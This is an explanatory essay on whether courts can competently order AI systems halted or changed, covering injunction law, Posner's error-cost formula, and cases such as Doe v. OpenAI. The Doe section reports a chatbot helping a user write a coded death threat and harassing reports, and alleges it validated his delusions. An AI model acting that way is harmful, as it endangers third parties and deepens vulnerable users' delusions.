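# Whether courts can competently order an AI system halted or modified

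## What a court order against an AI system is

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, enforceable by fines and other penalties. A court cannot command software, so an order to halt or change an AI system is legally an order to the company or person who runs it. Plaintiffs now want such orders for very different purposes, which may include locking a single user's account or changing how a chatbot behaves. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). Whether judges can competently issue such orders depends partly on the law of injunctions and partly on how AI products work.

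### From emergency request to final judgment

American courts, which have produced most of the case law, grant injunctions at three stages of a lawsuit. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency injunction that lasts until the judge can hear both sides properly. In some emergencies, Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to issue a TRO without notice to the defendant. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. A court grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff has won.

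A contract dispute from 1985 gives an idea of how quickly a court can issue an order before trial. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, told dealers on June 7 that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor asked for a temporary restraining order on June 18, and Judge Marvin Aspen granted it the next day, for twenty days. He made the distributor post a $5 million bond, from which Hospital Products could recover its losses if the order turned out to be wrong. He heard evidence on July 2 and 3 and issued a preliminary injunction on July 8. By then Hospital Products had dismissed its employees and a receiver had taken it over, and two months later it filed for bankruptcy. The case had not yet gone to trial when Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the injunction on appeal. Posner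 doubted that the injunction had caused the bankruptcy, while Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, thought it was certain to cause it.

Aspen's July order contained both basic kinds of injunction. Four of its terms were prohibitory, such as those barring Hospital Products from bypassing its distributor to make sales or appointing new distributors. The last was mandatory because it required a positive act, sending a correction to all the dealers by July 12. Judges generally want a stronger case before they grant a mandatory order ahead of trial. With software, the two kinds are often hard to separate. An order not to let children use a chatbot is worded as a prohibition, but the company can obey it only by building some way to tell who is a child.

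The purpose of an early order also affects how much a judge has to know. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, the law professor Samuel Bray (2025) describes the preliminary injunction as a "hold in place" order and objects that federal courts increasingly use it to decide cases early. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) explains that a judge can use the order to protect remedies the court may need at the end of the case, to preview the decision so that the parties settle, or to bring the decision forward. The last two uses work only if the judge predicts the winner correctly on thin evidence. To protect a remedy, the judge instead has to understand which final orders might be needed and how one side could make them useless in the meantime, as when a defendant is about to publish a disputed trade secret.

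A preliminary order is also fairly easy to revise. The judge can change or dissolve it at any time before judgment, under a less demanding standard than for a final injunction. Bray thinks judges should more often put an expiry date on such orders and have the parties propose milestones for reviewing them. That seems sensible for a product that its maker updates every few weeks.

### Where an AI service can be stopped or changed

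A chatbot involves several parts and processes, and a court can direct an order at any of them. The user logs in to an account and types a request into a product with various features. Filters, which are software around the model, may block or change the user's request or the model's reply. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that engineers set by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly against huge quantities of text and other data. The company stores the weights, loads copies of them onto many machines to answer users, and may collect users' conversations to help train the next version.

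| Point | What an order there could require | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Lock one person's access and keep the records of use | Nobody, though the person may open another account |
| Feature | Switch off one function, such as voice or image editing, for all users or some | Everyone who uses that function |
| Filter | Block a category of request or reply | Users whose harmless requests the filter catches by mistake |
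| Data collection | Stop gathering certain data or using it for training | Few users; models already trained on the data stay as they are |
| Deployed model | Withdraw the version now answering users, or replace it | All its users, and businesses that built products on it |
| Stored weights | Lock the files away, forbid copying, or delete them | The company, permanently if no copy survives |
| Training run | Pause or forbid the computation that produces a new model | The company and its future customers, but no present user |

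A company can lock an account or switch off a feature quickly, and its own records should show whether it did. Changing how a model behaves is harder. If a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions, engineers can't remove that tendency by deleting a line of code. They train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter, and then run an evaluation, a structured test of how often the system misbehaves. These changes usually reduce the misbehaviour without eliminating it, so an order that a model *never* do a certain thing may be impossible for any company to obey.

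The points also differ in whether the court can undo what it orders. A company that wins its case can get its model back if the judge had the weights locked away, but the win is worth little if the judge had them deleted. On Bray's view of what preliminary orders are for, deletion should therefore wait for the final judgment. The same reasoning can favour acting quickly to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, because once strangers hold copies, no later judgment will reach them all. A judge can see this before deciding who is right about the model.

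A single request for a court order may cover both the development of AI models and access to them. Florida's request, which Stan (2026) describes in *Stop calling it safe*, would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT.

### What the plaintiff must prove

For a preliminary injunction in federal court, Chief Justice John Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, set out four things that the plaintiff must establish:

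- The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning the legal claim itself.
- Without the order the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which is harm that money paid later could not make good.
- The balance of equities, a comparison of what each side stands to suffer, tips in the plaintiff's favour.
- The injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts in *Winter* had required a plaintiff with a strong claim to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court thought this too lenient. The plaintiff has to show that irreparable harm is likely and make a "clear showing" of being entitled to the order.

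*Winter* is also an example of a trial judge trying to redesign the use of a complex technology. Environmental groups sued the US Navy over sonar training off southern California, which they said injured whales and other marine mammals. The judge first banned the sonar from the exercises. An appeals court found the ban too broad, so the judge replaced it with six restrictions, and the Navy contested two of them. Those two required ships to shut the sonar down whenever anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, and to cut its power by 6 decibels in certain water conditions.

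The Supreme Court threw out both, without deciding whether the groups were likely to win their case. Roberts held that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs, and criticised the trial judge for weighing the two sides in one long sentence. He pointed out that raising the Navy's existing shutdown radius from 200 yards to 2,200 made the zone more than a hundred times larger in area. The lower courts had also dismissed senior officers' predictions about the effect on training because they found them speculative, and Roberts thought those predictions deserved deference. He was deferring to military judgment, and an AI company's engineers are not entitled to the same deference. But they will often be the only people who can say what harm a change to their product would do, and a judge who rejects their predictions without giving reasons risks reversal.

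Roberts also pointed out that even if the groups had won their claim that the Navy had to prepare an environmental impact statement, they would not have been entitled to an end to sonar training. A plaintiff who sues over an AI system's missing warning will meet the same objection when asking for a shutdown.

A plaintiff who has won must still meet the test in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (Justice Clarence Thomas, 2006) to get a permanent injunction. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money damages cannot adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships warrants an order, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Before *eBay*, the appeals court for patent cases had granted injunctions almost automatically after a finding of infringement. A plaintiff can now prove that an AI company broke the law and still receive only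 money.

State courts have their own tests for preliminary injunctions. California judges weigh the plaintiff's likelihood of winning together with the interim harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. Florida judges apply four factors close to the federal ones, but they require a "substantial likelihood" of success and call the order a temporary injunction.

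A request can fail on any one factor, and the same tests apply when an AI company makes the request. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images. Judge Donovan Frank refused a TRO. xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI*, quotes Frank's conclusion that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* (2026) that xAI later lost on a different factor, when the court found that the balance of equities weighed heavily in favour of the state.

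### Posner's formula

In the surgical stapler case Posner turned this weighing into algebra. A judge who must rule on an incomplete record can go wrong in two ways, by refusing an order to a plaintiff who deserved it or by granting one against a defendant who did not. Posner's advice was to pick the course with the smaller expected cost of error, and so to grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

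where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the plaintiff's harm if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the defendant's harm if the judge wrongly grants it. Only irreparable harm counts, so a bond that would repay the defendant makes Hd smaller. Harm to outsiders goes on whichever side it falls. Rearranged, the condition is that P must be greater than Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). The more the plaintiff has to lose compared with the defendant, the weaker the case that will do.

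Suppose a firm that sells bookkeeping software claims that a rival trained its AI assistant on stolen help files, and asks the court to switch off the assistant's tax feature until trial. The judge puts the firm's chance of winning at 40 per cent. Without an order, the firm would permanently lose customers worth $500,000. A wrongful order would cost the rival $300,000 beyond what the bond covers. The expected loss from wrongly refusing the order is 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000, and the expected loss from wrongly granting it is 0.6 × $300,000, or $180,000. The first figure is slightly larger, so the judge should grant the order. If the firm's chance of winning were 35 per cent, the figures would be $175,000 and $195,000, and the judge should refuse it.

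Now suppose the rival could keep the feature running behind a filter that blocks answers drawn from the disputed files. This would spare the plaintiff $400,000 in harm and cost the rival only $60,000. The comparison becomes $160,000 against $36,000, and the order would be justified if the plaintiff's chance of winning were above about 13 per cent. In this example, the choice of where to intervene matters far more than a few percentage points' difference in that chance. But somebody has to prove to the judge that the filter would catch most of those answers.

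Few courts put numbers into Posner's formula. Posner himself wrote that it was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that its factors "usually cannot be quantified". Swygert took up this point in his dissent, objecting that the majority had never put a number on any of its variables and that, in his view, nobody could. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, found that the formula had taken only "shallow root" among trial judges, who were unsure how to use it. A separate opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* (1986) noted that Posner's own court had already reaffirmed the traditional standards.

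*Winter* requires a plaintiff to show that it is "likely" to succeed. The bookkeeping firm passes Posner's test with its 40 per cent chance, but that is hardly "likely" in the ordinary sense. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, defended a sliding scale on which a very strong claim can make up for a lower likelihood of harm, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how far *Winter* allows one. AI cases also involve harms that can't be measured in the same unit. A judge may have to weigh the risk that a chatbot encourages a suicide against the loss of a service that millions of people use, and a dollar figure for either would be mostly invented. Posner's formula is still a decent checklist, because it makes a judge consider the harm from wrongly granting an order as well as from wrongly refusing one.

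### Three questions of competence

Lawyers often use "competence" to mean legal authority, but here it means ability. A court may lack the authority to make even a simple order, because the company is outside its jurisdiction or because free-speech law protects what the order would suppress. It may also have full authority to make an order that no engineer could carry out. Assessing a court's ability involves answering three questions.

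Before trial, a court may be no better at predicting the harm an AI system will cause than at predicting who will win. Judge Mosman, in a logging case that Bray quotes, thought that trial judges at the preliminary stage are much better at predicting harm. In that case, both sides agreed that loggers would work more than 1,600 acres without an injunction. AI disputes often have no such agreed starting point. Experts may disagree about whether a chatbot caused one user's breakdown and whether the current version would do the same to another. Bray expects more mistakes about the merits where the facts need development and the legal questions are new, and AI lawsuits tend to have both problems.

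Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to state its terms specifically. The sonar restrictions had other problems, but they were stated in yards and decibels, so a ship's officer could tell what they required. No comparable unit exists for how "safe" an AI system's answer is or how "harmful" a conversation is. Unless the judge supplies a measure, the company's engineers will have to choose their own.

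Even when an order is measurable, a court can find it hard to check whether the company has obeyed. Navy lookouts with binoculars could see a pod of dolphins, but beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so a crew could follow the 2,200-yard rule faithfully with a whale underneath the ship. With an AI product, the company normally keeps the records of what the system said and runs the evaluations, and it can replace the model overnight. Unless the court gives someone else access, most of what it learns about compliance will come from the company itself.

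## Emergency orders and orders made without hearing the other side

A judge who relies on an AI company for technical facts is at the greatest disadvantage in an emergency, when the judge may have a day or less to decide, with nobody from the company in the room. American federal law sets conditions at every step for an order made ex parte, meaning after the judge has heard only the side requesting it.

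### How Rule 65(b) works

Under Rule 65, a federal court can issue a preliminary injunction "only on notice to the adverse party", so a temporary restraining order is the only kind of injunction a company might first hear about after the judge has signed it. To get one without notice, the plaintiff has to give the court sworn facts and a lawyer's certificate.

The plaintiff must state specific facts in an affidavit (a sworn written statement) or a sworn complaint. Those facts must show that "immediate and irreparable injury will result before the adverse party can be ...", according to *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a summary by the law firm Florida Justice. Evidence that a chatbot is dangerous must therefore also show that the injury would occur before the company's lawyers could be heard, even by telephone.

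In the certificate, the plaintiff's lawyer must describe any attempts to give notice and the reasons for doing without it. Some states have a nearly identical requirement, such as the one in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 65. Injunctions*. The lawyer might report, for example, calling the company's legal department four times and reaching voicemail. If the lawyer never called, he or she has to explain why a warning would have made things worse.

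If the judge signs the order, it must include the date and hour, a description of the injury, and the reasons why the injury is irreparable and why the court acted without notice. It expires at the time the judge sets, which can be no more than 14 days away. The judge can extend it for the same period for good cause, but any longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* give the preliminary injunction hearing priority over everything except older matters of the same kind. If the plaintiff doesn't pursue the injunction at that hearing, the court must dissolve the order. The company can also ask the court to lift or change the order on two days' notice, or on shorter notice if the judge agrees, which a company will usually want if its online service has been switched off.

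Rule 65(c) requires the plaintiff to give security, normally a bond like the one in the surgical stapler case, in an amount the judge sets. The federal government is exempt, according to *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The proper sum may be close to nothing for an order locking one account, but for an order withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses pay for, it could be more than any individual plaintiff could raise. A judge who takes security seriously can therefore use it as a rough check on how broad an order the plaintiff seeks.

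The 14-day limit applies to orders issued without notice. Once both sides have appeared, a "temporary" order can last much longer. On June 20, 2025, a federal judge in California issued a TRO in a dispute over OpenAI's use of the name "io" for hardware, which a company called iyO said infringed its trademark. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) later recounted that an appeals court upheld the TRO that December and that iyO moved for a preliminary injunction only on February 20, 2026, eight months after the first order. By then OpenAI had decided to drop the name, and it suggested leaving the TRO in force and postponing the hearing to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). In a similar dispute over the name "Cameo" for a feature of OpenAI's video generator, Judge Eumi Lee extended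 a TRO by 45 days because her decision would not be ready in time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on 'Cameo' Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025) reported. A company can tolerate a ban on a name for a year and a half, but it would be much less willing to accept a temporary order that paused a model.

### Why the Supreme Court confined one-sided orders

In August 1966 a white supremacist group, the National States Rights Party, held a rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the next night. Local officials obtained a ten-day court order against further rallies without trying to notify the group, which then called off the second rally. In *Carroll v. President and Commissioners of Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court set the order aside. Justice Abe Fortas's opinion accepted that courts sometimes need to issue short orders without notice, but held that an applicant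 for an order restraining speech must show that it was impossible to notify the other side and give it a chance to take part.

Fortas cared about the quality of the decision as well as fairness to the speakers. An order against speech has to be as narrow as possible, and a judge who has heard only one side's account of the facts has little idea how narrow it could be. The same reasoning applies to software even where no speech is at stake. A plaintiff who wants a voice-cloning tool stopped will probably ask for the whole product to be taken offline. The company's engineer, if heard, might explain that cloning runs as a separate service and that the rest of the product could keep running without it.

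*Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1974) addressed how long such an order lasts. Employers in California obtained a state-court TRO against a strike in May 1970, and the union moved the case to federal court, where a judge refused to dissolve the order. When the union struck again in November, the judge held it in contempt and fined it $200,000. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that the union had not violated the order, because it had expired months earlier and the judge's refusal to dissolve it had not turned it into a preliminary injunction. Marshall wrote that a one-sided order may preserve the status quo for as long as it takes to hold a hearing, "and no longer". Employers who wanted more time had to return to court and prove their case.

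### *Doe v. OpenAI*

The fullest example of an emergency order against an AI company concerns one man's ChatGPT account. His former girlfriend, suing as Jane Doe, filed a case in San Francisco on April 9, 2026 and asked for a temporary restraining order the next day. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), written by her law firm, Edelson PC, gives her side. After months of heavy ChatGPT use, the man believed that he had cured sleep apnea and that a trillion-dollar industry was against him. He used the chatbot to produce dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about Doe and sent them to her family, friends and clients. He also left threatening voicemails, had ChatGPT put a death threat into code, and sent the coded threat to her family.

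Police arrested him in January, and he faced four felony charges, including assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent and ordered him into a mental health facility. He went free on April 8 because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

In August 2025, OpenAI's safety systems flagged the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company shut it down. OpenAI upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised to him for the inconvenience. Doe reported him by name in November. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

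Judge Harold Kahn ruled on April 13, the Monday after the application. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported two terms of the ruling, though Doe had asked for much more.

| What Doe asked the court to order | What Kahn reportedly ordered |
|---|---|
| Deny the man access to ChatGPT and all other OpenAI products | His account stays locked until a hearing on May 6 |
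| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | No order reported; OpenAI had promised some steps |
| Tell Doe if he tries to get in | No order reported |
| Warn other potential victims, and the police, of any threat | No order reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | Copies of the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17 |

Little of the evidence concerned technology, but that hardly mattered for the account lock. California requires an applicant for an order of this kind to file a declaration from someone with personal knowledge of the facts. Doe filed her own and one from a lawyer, Ari Scharg, attaching emails between the man and OpenAI, samples of the reports and a screenshot of his chat titles. No engineer gave evidence. To support the claim that OpenAI had designed its GPT-4o model to validate delusions, the application just cited Edelson PC's *Complaint*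 (2026). But Kahn could order the account locked without deciding anything about GPT-4o's design, and OpenAI's own emails showed that it had locked the account before. Ensuring that the man never opened another account would have been much harder, since a person can sign up again with a new email address.

OpenAI got a hearing, even though the application has "ex parte" in its title. California lawyers use the phrase for requests made on short notice as well as for those made without notice. Edelson PC emailed OpenAI's lawyers before 10 a.m. on April 9, and they replied that day that they would appear and that OpenAI would suspend the account pending a full review. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. On either date, the suspension came before Kahn's order, which made it binding on a company that had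 once changed its mind overnight.

At the hearing, OpenAI raised the user's right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) relays the account of a research assistant who listened to the hearing for the law professor Eugene Volokh. OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The company argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would likewise be far too broad, because it would stop the user from looking up ordinary information. As Volokh understood it, Kahn did not discuss the point.

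Volokh thought the procedure raised serious constitutional concerns, though he allowed that some emergency order of this sort might be justifiable. OpenAI is free to drop a customer, but a court that compels it to do so restricts that customer's speech, and this customer was neither a party to the case nor present. Doe's lawyers told the court that his account held a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" and presented it as evidence of violent plans, and neither he nor a lawyer for him was there to explain the title. Volokh, who had read the exhibits, guessed that it referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen.

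Doe's lawyers also told the court that "the cost of complying with a TRO is zero". For OpenAI that was nearly true. But Posner's formula also counts harm to outsiders, so the man's loss of access weighed against the order. That loss was probably still small compared with the threats to Doe, especially over three weeks, and the account lock looks right given what the judge had in front of him.

The order to hand over the chat logs is harder to defend as an emergency measure. OpenAI can reopen a locked account on May 6, but disclosing the user's conversations to Doe's lawyers can't be undone. His privacy rights in them are also unsettled. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, requires the authorities to get a warrant for AI users' prompts and the replies. If the Act covers chat logs, a private plaintiff's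 right to them is also doubtful. But Doe had a pressing reason to learn whether the user was planning to hurt her, and only OpenAI could tell her.

What happened on May 6 is not publicly clear. The outlets that covered the April order do not seem to have reported the hearing, an extension or a longer injunction.

### The Meta employees' request

Three months later another California judge refused an emergency order in a case where the AI system was much harder to inspect. Meta had announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. Twenty-six employees sued, alleging that a "constellation" of AI-assisted tools had scored and ranked workers for dismissal, using output measures that counted against anyone who had taken leave. According to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, the law firm Manatt's account of the case, the employees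 asked the court to stop Meta from dismissing them and to make it preserve its data.

Judge William Orrick refused the TRO on July 17, five days before the layoffs were to begin. Wiessner reported for Reuters that the merits of the claims were going to private arbitration in any event. Orrick thought the employees had raised "serious questions" but had not shown irreparable harm. Of the five kinds of harm they listed, an arbitrator could remedy four, such as lost health insurance and unvested shares, with money or something comparable. Orrick wrote that the fifth, loss of immigration status, was likely to be irreparable. Four of the employees held visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

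Orrick did not grant those four an order either. He told Meta to file a declaration explaining how and why it had selected them, and left the employees free to seek a preliminary injunction with fuller evidence about the criteria and systems. CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open* reported that he expected to rule on the injunction in August and might change his mind once he knew more. Kahn could act at once because everyone understood what locking an account involved, but Orrick did not know what part, if any, the software had played in choosing these people, so he used the emergency hearing to start finding out.

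### When an order without notice could be justified

The judge did not rule without hearing the company in either case, and there is seldom any need to with a large developer. Edelson PC listed seven lawyers for OpenAI at one firm, Mayer Brown, in four cities. A plaintiff can hardly swear that harm will occur before any of them can be reached. The same is true of Florida's request to halt ChatGPT's development, though the press called it an emergency. Notice alone can also solve the problem, because a company that learns of a threat may act before the judge does.

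Plaintiffs who want to skip notice commonly say that the defendant would destroy evidence if warned, but courts want proof. In *Reno Air Racing Association v. McCord* (2006), a trademark case against a souvenir seller, a federal appeals court required the plaintiff to show that the defendant, or people like him, had a record of disposing of evidence or defying court orders. Few established AI companies would meet that description. They do delete records in the ordinary course of business, but a judge can stop that after hearing both sides. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, directed the company to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. That order followed a conference and letters to the court. Bloomberg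 Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that OpenAI challenged the order and lost. The users whose deleted conversations the company now had to keep perhaps needed a hearing most.

A threatened release of model weights makes a better case for proceeding without notice, because no court could undo the release. If a former employee has copied a company's weights and announced online that he will publish them at midnight, notice from the company's lawyers might lead him to publish sooner. The case is weaker if a known developer has scheduled an open release for Friday, since its lawyers can appear on Thursday and the judge can ask them to promise a short delay while the court reads the papers. If weights count as speech, *Carroll* makes the plaintiff's task harder still, because a risk that notice will backfire does not make notice impossible.

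The last candidate is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, which is already doing damage. Whoever runs the agent can usually stop it in minutes, while even a quick judge needs hours, so the victim should call the operator first, and that call itself gives notice. A one-sided order is therefore useful mainly when nobody answers. The plaintiff may then want the cloud company whose servers the agent runs on to stop it, but an injunction binds only the parties, their staff and others who act for them, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A company that only rents out computers may not fall into any of these groups, so the plaintiff might have to sue it too.

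In all three situations the judge hears no technical rebuttal. The American Bar Association's model rules make up for a little of this by requiring a lawyer at a one-sided hearing to disclose the material facts that hurt the client's case as well as those that help it. But a lawyer can disclose only what he knows, and someone outside the company won't know that the "unused" model he wants switched off also screens another product for child abuse images. As a middle course, judges can order a defendant to change nothing for three hours, have the plaintiff's lawyer phone everyone who might answer, and then hold a video hearing with whoever turns up.

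### A hypothetical emergency, hour by hour

In this invented example, a company that arranges refrigerated transport discovers on a Friday morning that someone is cancelling its deliveries. The cancellation messages come from an AI booking agent run by a small start-up that the company has never dealt with.

- 6:30 a.m. Dispatchers find that 40 hauliers received cancellation emails overnight in the company's name. Nine loads of food and medicine are still on the dock. The company can't block the emails, because they go from the start-up's servers straight to the hauliers.
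- 7:15 a.m. The company emails and telephones the start-up. It gets an automatic reply.
- 8:30 a.m. A dispatcher and the IT manager sign declarations. They attach six of the emails, with the technical headers that identify the sending account.
- 10:00 a.m. The company's lawyer files a complaint, a request for a TRO and a certificate listing five attempts to reach the start-up, with the time of each. The draft order would shut down the entire agent.
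- 11:30 a.m. The judge holds a hearing by telephone, and the clerk tries the founder's mobile number without success. The judge asks how many other customers use the agent. The IT manager has no idea, so the judge crosses out the shutdown.
- 12:20 p.m. The judge signs an order covering one thing: the start-up must stop the identified account from sending messages to the 40 listed hauliers. It must also keep its logs. The order gives the hour of signing and the reasons for acting without notice, sets security at $10,000 and expires at 5 p.m. on Monday. The start-up may telephone the court at any time to ask for a change.
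- 1:05 p.m. The founder gets off a flight, reads the order and blocks the messages.
- 2:00 p.m. The founder's lawyer calls the court. Eleven of the hauliers are also customers of the start-up, and the block has stopped their genuine collection times from going out.
- 3:00 p.m. With both sides on the line, the judge limits the order to messages that use the transport company's name. An engineer at the start-up says that she can filter for that within half an hour.
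- Monday, 10:00 a.m. The judge hears evidence on whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The engineer has traced the cancellations to a customer who pasted the wrong list of hauliers into the agent's instructions.

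## How much judges understand about AI, and how they learn it

The judge in the refrigerated transport example needed to know only which messages to stop, not how an AI agent works. A judge who orders a company to change a model's behaviour has to understand more. The best-known measurement of judges' scientific knowledge is twenty-five years old and was not about AI, and the main recent survey of federal judges and AI covered their use of it but not their knowledge of it.

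### What surveys have measured

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001) about the test for scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case the Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers, who decide whether an expert's method is sound enough for the court to rely on. A judge can ask whether the method is testable, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it.

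The researchers drew a random sample to represent state judges across the country. They interviewed the judges by telephone, then asked them a second set of questions by telephone or post. They wanted to learn what judges thought of the four criteria, whether they understood the scientific meaning of each, and how they would apply them. Response rates were high, at 71 per cent for the first part and 81 per cent for the second.

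Moreno notes in *Eyes Wide Shut* that 94 per cent of the judges interviewed found the *Daubert* test of some or a great deal of value. But only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. A 2002 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times drew on a related report, also based on interviews with 400 state judges. A majority understood peer review and general acceptance, but "many judges did not recognize their lack of understanding".

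These figures are harsh, partly because Gatowski and her colleagues counted only clear explanations. Many of the judges must have retired by now. Still, the error rate is the concept a judge most needs to understand when a company promises that a filter will work.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded. About 62 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. Legal research products were the most popular. The AI features of Westlaw, a legal database, had been used by 38 per cent, and ChatGPT by 29 per cent. District judges, who hear most requests for federal injunctions, used AI less than bankruptcy and magistrate judges, and 47 per cent had used none of the listed tools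 at work. With so few responses, the differences between types of judge are only suggestive.

Self-reported use also reveals little about understanding. Fifteen judges reported using at least one of the listed tools, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work" two questions later. Three of them were weekly users. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this was an oversight or reflected infrequent use, but some of the judges may not think of a legal search tool as AI. Another respondent asked whether text prediction counted.

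Judges learn something about AI by using chatbots. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. Anyone who has seen that will doubt a company's claim that its chatbot never invents things, but will be no better at judging whether extra training could halve how often it does. A judge can also use AI confidently while knowing little about how it works. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida used an AI tool to research a question in the middle of a hearing. This shows that he is comfortable with the tool, but not whether he knows how to test one.

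Most judges have had little formal training in AI. In Jaitley's survey, 61 per cent said that court administrators hadn't offered them any or that they weren't sure whether it had been offered, and only about one district judge in six had attended any. The researchers think judges need more training, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

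It is less clear that training improves judges' decisions. *Results from a National Survey of Judges Support New Efforts*, published by CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. The study itself, *Judges and forensic science education*, found no association between judges' earlier training and how reliable they thought forensic methods were. Judges with training did believe more strongly in actively screening forensic evidence, and said that they did so. Neither result measures accuracy. To measure it, researchers would have to give judges evidence of known quality and see whether the trained ones sorted it better.

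Experience with *Daubert* seems to have changed how often judges limit or exclude expert evidence more than their reasons for doing so. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998, before and after the decision. The share of trials in which judges limited or excluded some expert evidence rose from 25 to 41 per cent. But their most common reasons in 1998 were traditional, such as irrelevance or an unqualified witness. They cited an unknown or excessive error rate in fewer than 2 per cent of the cases where they excluded evidence.

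### How a generalist judge picks up technical facts

In an American lawsuit, judges learn mostly from the parties. Each side hires experts, who write reports and then answer questions from both sides' lawyers. Judges can also use other methods. In the 1998 survey, Krafka and colleagues asked all 619 active federal district judges which of these they used in civil cases. The last column of the table gives a possible use for each method in an AI dispute.

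| Method | Judges who used it | Possible use in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Question the experts from the bench | 94% | Find out which version of the model an expert tested |
| Have the parties exchange expert reports early | 92% | See where the two sides' tests differ |
| Hold a pretrial hearing on whether to admit expert evidence | 77% | Examine how an expert arrived at an error rate |
| Do their own research | 41% | Learn the basic vocabulary |
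| Ask the parties for special instruction | 39% | See how the parts of the product fit together |
| Appoint an expert | 26% | Get a test from someone neither side chose |

Cross-examination can work well even if the lawyer is not an engineer. Suppose a company's expert testifies that its chatbot encouraged delusions in only 2 per cent of test conversations. The plaintiff's lawyer asks how long those conversations were, and the expert says five messages each. The plaintiff had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot over several months. Even a judge who knows nothing about model weights can see that the test missed the situation in dispute.

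But the lawyer has to know to ask, and the experts have to be candid. Judges in the 1998 survey rated the frequency of twelve possible problems with expert evidence from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent). The most frequent, at 3.69, was experts abandoning objectivity and arguing for the side that hired them. The cost of experts was second, at 3.05. Both problems are likely to be worse in AI cases. An expert working for the company can run the model with full access to its records, while the plaintiff's expert may have only the public product and whatever the company has disclosed.

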